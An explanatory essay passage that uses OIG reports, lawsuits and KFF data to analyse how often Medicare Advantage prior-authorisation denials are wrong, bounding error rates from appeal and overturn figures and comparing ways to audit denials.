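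Suppose an insurer approves 880 of 1,000 requests for rehabilitation, and 800 of those patients benefit. The other 120 never receive the care, so anywhere from 0 to 120 of them could have benefited from it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation mathematically. If the decision-maker used information that is missing from the data, researchers may be able to calculate only a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, they must assume that accepted and refused people with the same recorded characteristics would have had similar outcomes, and that people of every recorded type had some chance of acceptance.

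An auditor can still check Pruitt's entitlement from her file. The missing outcome matters when researchers ask how much the denial harmed her.

### Nursing-facility requests in June 2024

MedPage Today's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports counts from a 2026 HHS OIG study of nursing-facility admission requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors processed in June 2024. The insurers, which covered 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests (12%). Patients and their clinicians appealed 2,445 of those denials (18%), and the insurers reversed 2,313 of the appealed denials (95%).

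The contractor naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Because naviHealth handled half of all requests, it issued roughly 7,700 of the 13,500 denials. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall figure largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals and reversed 99.7% of them. But these numbers imply that the other 18 insurers together reversed about 91% of theirs, so the figure would be high even without UnitedHealth.

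Denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23% between insurers. Reviewers refused 40% of requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Some residents may have needed only the help with washing and dressing that they already received, which would make those refusals correct. Reviewers may also have assumed this without checking, and someone would have to read the files to find out.

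Pruitt's case would not appear in this study, which counted only requests for admission. Her insurer approved her admission and then ended her stay.

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the same insurers and month for two more expensive kinds of care. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy after events such as strokes. The insurers denied 65% of requests for the hospitals and 54% for the rehabilitation facilities.

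MedCity News (2026) reports that the three largest insurers, UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Health, each denied between 71% and 80% of the long-term hospital requests, compared with 42% for all other insurers. For rehabilitation facilities, they denied between 51% and 66%, compared with 41%.

Patients who won their appeals still lost time. According to Medicare Rights Center's *Largest MA Organizations Have Disproportionate Denial Rates for Some Post-Acute Care*, the median time from the first request to the appeal decision was six days for long-term hospitals and five for rehabilitation facilities. The wait was ten days or more for 16% of the long-term hospital appeals and 8% of the rehabilitation appeals. Most of these patients were probably waiting in a hospital, and many plans charge members for each day there.

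### Between 17% and 99%

The overturn rate is the share of *appealed* denials that insurers reversed. To see what it implies about all denials, let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appeal and $r$ the share of appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every reversal corrected a mistake and that every denial the insurer upheld was right. The share of all denials that were wrong, $W$, then satisfies

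$$ar \;\le\; W \;\le\; ar + (1-a).$$

The lower limit assumes that every denial nobody appealed was correct. For nursing facilities, that gives 2,313 wrongful denials out of 13,500, or about 17%. The upper limit assumes that all 11,055 unappealed denials were wrong, which raises the total to 13,368, or about 99%.

The next table makes the same calculation for all three kinds of care, using appeal rates from KFF.

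| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share of denials that were wrong | Highest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The overturn rates differ widely, but the lower limits are close together because patients appealed more often when the care was more intensive. The ranking reverses when successful appeals are measured as a share of requests instead of denials. Nursing facilities, whose 95% overturn rate drew the headlines, then rank lowest. About 2% of people who asked for a nursing facility were refused and then won an appeal, compared with about 7% for rehabilitation facilities and about 8% for long-term hospitals.

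### Who appeals

A range from 17% to 99% is almost useless to a regulator. People don't appeal at random, so we can't safely narrow the range by assuming that the denials nobody appealed resemble the ones that people did. That assumption would imply that 95% of all nursing-facility denials were wrong. The following invented insurers illustrate the problem.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
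| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 950 |
| Appeals against wrongful denials | 171 | 171 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 9 | 9 |
| Overturn rate | 95% | 95% |

Suppose two insurers deny the same number of patients. At insurer A, most patients with a good case appeal and few others do. At insurer B, 18% of patients appeal regardless of how strong their case is. Both insurers would report an 18% appeal rate and a 95% overturn rate, although B wrongly denies nearly five times as many people.

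Real patients probably fall between these extremes. A hospital's staff are more likely to help with an appeal they expect to win, which would make the denials left unappealed less often wrong. But whether a patient appeals also depends on their ability to do so. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, points out that older people with cognitive decline may struggle to appeal, and that relatives may have to learn the process during a family crisis. A patient with dementia and no family nearby may therefore never appeal, even with an excellent case.

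### What a reversal means

The lower limit of 17% may be too high, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was reasonable when it was made. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, says that reversals often happen after a doctor's office sends information missing from the original request. A patient's condition can also worsen between the request and the appeal. If half of the nursing-facility reversals happened for reasons like these, the lower limit would fall to about 9%.

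Insurers also have a reason to reverse doubtful denials when they are appealed. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's quality rating suffers if that reviewer sides with the patient. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might therefore prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed.

The inspector general's investigators said their data could not show whether any denial was inappropriate, according to Healthcare Dive. Yet their nursing-facility report, as quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, described each overturned denial as a case where the services were "medically necessary and covered by Medicare". Both statements can be true if the first is about whether reviewers made mistakes and the second is about whether patients were owed the care. Suppose Pruitt's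 hospital forgets to send her therapy notes, her insurer refuses admission, and the notes arrive with the appeal. She needed the care all along, so she belongs in a count of patients who had to fight for care they were owed, but her denial may not belong in a count of reviewer mistakes because the reviewer did not have the notes.

Yaver proposes requiring insurers to explain each reversal. This would take little work, since someone at the insurer already knows the reason, and it would distinguish denials caused by missing documents from bad decisions.

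Overturn rates also depend on the stage of the appeal. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, reviewers at the independent stage overturned only 3.0% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2022, down from 7.1% in 2016. These reviewers see only the cases that insurers have already refused to reverse, so we would expect a low rate if insurers concede the strong appeals. Neither the 3% nor the 95% applies to denials in general.

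The think tank FREOPP has built a "Wrongful-Denial Index" from overturned denials, which it calls the cleanest public signal of error. The signal is useful for choosing which insurers to investigate, but it would make a poor target because an insurer could improve its score by rejecting more appeals or making them harder to file. Humana reversed only 14% of the rehabilitation denials its members appealed, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan reversed 86%. Humana's lower rate may mean that its original decisions were better, or that it was less willing to reverse bad ones.

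### The "90% error rate"

The same arithmetic applies to the 90% error rate alleged in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, which is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* puts the appeal rate at about 0.2%. If both figures are accurate, appeals have overturned about 0.18% of all denials, and the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

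The 0.2% figure, however, comes from Affordable Care Act plans, where insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

The inspector general's 97% figure does not vindicate the plaintiffs, although it is higher than their 90%. NaviHealth approved 86% of the admission requests it handled, so even if every denial was wrong, wrongful denials would make up only 14% of its decisions. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict to review admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data begin. If that is true, the 97% is not evidence about the tool. Measuring the tool's error would require comparing its forecasts with the number of days that independent clinicians think each patient needed.

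The plaintiffs don't need the 90% figure, because evidence that managers punished staff for departing from the forecast would support their case at almost any error rate.

### Having doctors read a random sample

The best evidence on how often denials are wrong comes from HHS OIG's 2022 study, because its investigators chose denials at random instead of waiting for patients to appeal. They listed every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. They then drew 250 refusals of prior authorisation from the list, sampling large, medium and small insurers separately, and discarded three that didn't qualify.

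Experts in Medicare's coding and coverage rules read each file first. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor in a suitable specialty reviewed the patient's records. A denial counted as medically wrong only if a panel of three doctors agreed that the patient needed the service and a coding expert then confirmed that the request met Medicare's other rules. A single doctor could usually uphold a denial, so the procedure favoured insurers.

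The reviewers concluded that 13.3% of the refusals met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That implies about 1,600 wrongful denials by these insurers in one week, or about 85,000 in a year if the week was typical.

An earlier inspector general's report had found that insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016. Using that as an error rate would overestimate the doctors' figure more than fivefold. Dividing successful appeals by all denials gives an estimate that is too low. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million denials after an appeal, or just under 6%, which is less than half the share that the doctors judged wrong the following year.

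Insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the study's sample that a patient or clinician had appealed. But within three months they had reversed only about a fifth of all the wrongful denials in the sample. The sample is too small to make that fraction precise, but it suggests that appeals worked well for the people who used them, while most errors went uncorrected.

Many of the wrongful denials followed from a rule the insurer had written. One insurer's criteria treated canes and walkers as similar devices and allowed one every five years, so it denied a \$112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within that time. Medicare has no such limit, and the doctors decided that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. The denial followed the insurer's rule correctly, and the insurer had not reversed it when the investigators asked for the file. Other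 insurers demanded X-rays before a scan, or asked for documents they already had.

The reviewers judged that 18% of refusals to pay for care patients had already received were wrong, mostly because of human error or faulty programming. One insurer told the investigators that a single programming mistake might have affected 163 other bills. An engineer can find and fix a fault like that, whereas the cane rule would have kept producing the same denials even if the software worked correctly.

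The 13% figure has several limits:

- It describes one week in 2019, before the 2023 federal rule on coverage criteria. When the investigators did their work, they couldn't tell whether CMS would have allowed some of the criteria.
- It covers all services together. With so few wrongful denials in the sample, the investigators could not estimate separate rates for nursing facilities, scans or equipment.
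- The insurers supplied the files, and the investigators could not check whether anything was missing.
- Reasonable doctors can disagree about medical need, and the study doesn't report how often a different panel would have reached a different answer.

For these reasons, 13% should not be applied to nursing-facility denials in 2024, when appeals alone overturned 17% of denials. But the method would work just as well there. Suppose investigators drew 400 of the 11,055 denials that nobody appealed and found that 52 were wrong. If every reversal also counted as an error, about 28% of all the denials would have been wrong, with a margin of about three percentage points. Reading 400 files would narrow the range of possible error rates from 82 percentage points to about six. HHS OIG says it will review a sample of files on care after hospital stays.

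The US food assistance programme, SNAP, already measures errors of this kind routinely. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* assesses decisions to refuse, end or suspend assistance. In 2023, 17% of those decisions were inaccurate. The official error rate was 44.5% because it also includes late notices, unclear letters and other procedural faults, so quoting it as the share of families wrongly refused would be another version of the 90% mistake. The official rate for 2024 was 43.81%, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026). FRAC complains that the system punishes states for payment errors but does not reward them for ensuring access. If an agency loses money only for its other mistakes, measuring wrongful refusals may change little.

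### Other ways to look for wrongful denials

Reviewing randomly selected files works when reviewers can compare them with written coverage rules. It works less well for a care-management programme or a donor liver, where nobody is entitled to a particular place. It also can't measure how a denial affected the patient's health. Investigators have other methods for studying these allocations and measuring health effects.

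| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare health at equal scores | Whether a score understates one group's illness | Which individuals should have received care |
| Run simulated patients through the system | Whether one changed fact alters the decision | How many real patients the fault affects |
| Compare people just either side of a threshold | The average effect of a denial on people near the threshold | The effect on anyone far from it, or whether the rules entitled them to care |
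| Re-review a random sample of unappealed denials | How many broke the coverage rules | How much those patients' health suffered |
| Follow up patients after a denial | Deaths, hospital stays, private payments and care that patients went without | What would have happened if the insurer had paid |

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital cost score by comparing patients with equal scores. This comparison requires a reasonably complete measure of health that isn't the score's target.

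Simulated patients helped expose the faults in the UK liver score. An insurer, or a regulator with access to its system, could run a similar test by adding the sentence "cannot climb four steps" to Pruitt's file and checking whether the decision changes. This test is fast and needs no outcome data, but it doesn't show how many real patients a fault affects.

The threshold comparison comes closest to an experiment. Suppose software recommends rehabilitation for everyone with a score of 60 or more. Patients who score 59 and 61 are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the recommendation. Say 24% of patients just below the threshold return to hospital within 90 days, compared with 18% of those just above it. Because reviewers sometimes override the software, 30% of the lower group and 80% of the upper group get rehabilitation. The 6-point difference in returns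 comes from a 50-point difference in rehabilitation, so for patients who would get rehabilitation only if they reached the threshold, it cut the chance of a return by about $0.06/0.5$, or 12 percentage points.

This calculation fails if doctors learn to raise a 59 to a 60, because the two groups are then no longer alike. It also doesn't cover a patient with a score of 20, who may have suffered the worst error in the system. Pruitt's weak leg is missing from her file, so her score could be far from any cutoff.

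Researchers can use differences between reviewers in a similar way. If an insurer assigns files at random, and one reviewer approves 90% while another approves 80%, the first reviewer's approved patients include some whom the second would have refused. Researchers can then see how such patients fare with care. The wide gaps between insurers in the 2026 studies aren't enough on their own, because the insurers' members may also differ in health.

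Of these methods, only following up refused patients would reveal that Pruitt could not leave the house. Insurance claims would record a broken wrist but not a month indoors or the savings a family spent on private care, so researchers would have to telephone people as well as search the records. They would also need a comparison group, such as patients just above a threshold, before attributing what they found to the denial.

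For insured care, random re-review should come first because it addresses the legal question, takes a few hundred hours of doctors' time, and includes people who never complained.

### What published totals conceal

Since March 2026, insurers in several US programmes have had to publish prior authorisation figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first year's figures from the largest insurers.

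| Programme | Standard requests denied in 2025 | Appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act plans on the federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The rules require percentages but not counts. Without the number of appeals, nobody can calculate even the lower limit on wrongful denials. If patients appealed 1% of the Medicare Advantage denials, successful appeals would account for 0.7% of all denials. If patients appealed half, successful appeals would account for a third. An insurer that reports that 0% of appeals succeeded may have rejected every appeal or received none.

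A single denial rate for all services also hides how often the people with the most at stake are denied. Suppose an insurer denies 5% of 99,000 routine requests and 65% of 1,000 requests for admission to long-term hospitals. Its overall denial rate would be 5.6%. If it approved every hospital request, that rate would fall only to 4.95%.

The denial rate can even rise when an insurer becomes less restrictive. Some insurers, and the WISeR model, exempt doctors with high approval rates from review, which is called gold carding. Suppose an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests, then exempts doctors who sent 500 of those requests and received 10 of the denials. It now denies 90 of the remaining 500, so its denial rate rises from 10% to 18% although ten fewer patients are refused. KFF found in earlier work that Medicare Advantage insurers with more requests per member tended to deny a smaller share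 of them, so insurers with quite different denial rates had similar numbers of denials per member.

That pattern is also a reason not to read the 12% for 2025 as a jump from the 7.7% for 2024. KFF weighted the newer figure by enrolment, which gives more influence to insurers that receive few requests and deny many of them.

Request-level data would have one row for each request, giving the service, the contractor, the decision and the result of any appeal. HHS OIG could then separate naviHealth's denials from other contractors' and notice the 40% refusal rate for nursing-home residents. If the data also included the reason for each denial and reversal, investigators could see how often missing documents were the cause. They could use these patterns to choose which files to review, though the patterns would not prove that a particular denial was wrong.

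Massachusetts has tried something close to this for private insurance. In 2025 the state made insurers submit counts for each category of service. It then banned prior authorisation for a range of services from in-network doctors, including some that insurers had nearly always approved, such as physical therapy and radiology for people with cancer.

Federal progress is slower. CMS now tells insurers that it expects counts, and a rule it proposed in 2026 would require them, along with the share of requests that remain denied after appeal. The rule would not require figures for each service. Medicare Advantage insurers can submit those figures voluntarily through a separate CMS pilot. The administration intends to make them compulsory from 2027, though KFF expects it will be several years before the data are available. A bill in Congress would also make these insurers report how many requests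 they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI, which is not part of any current federal metric.

HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect request-level data, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation, and OIG lists it as unimplemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026.
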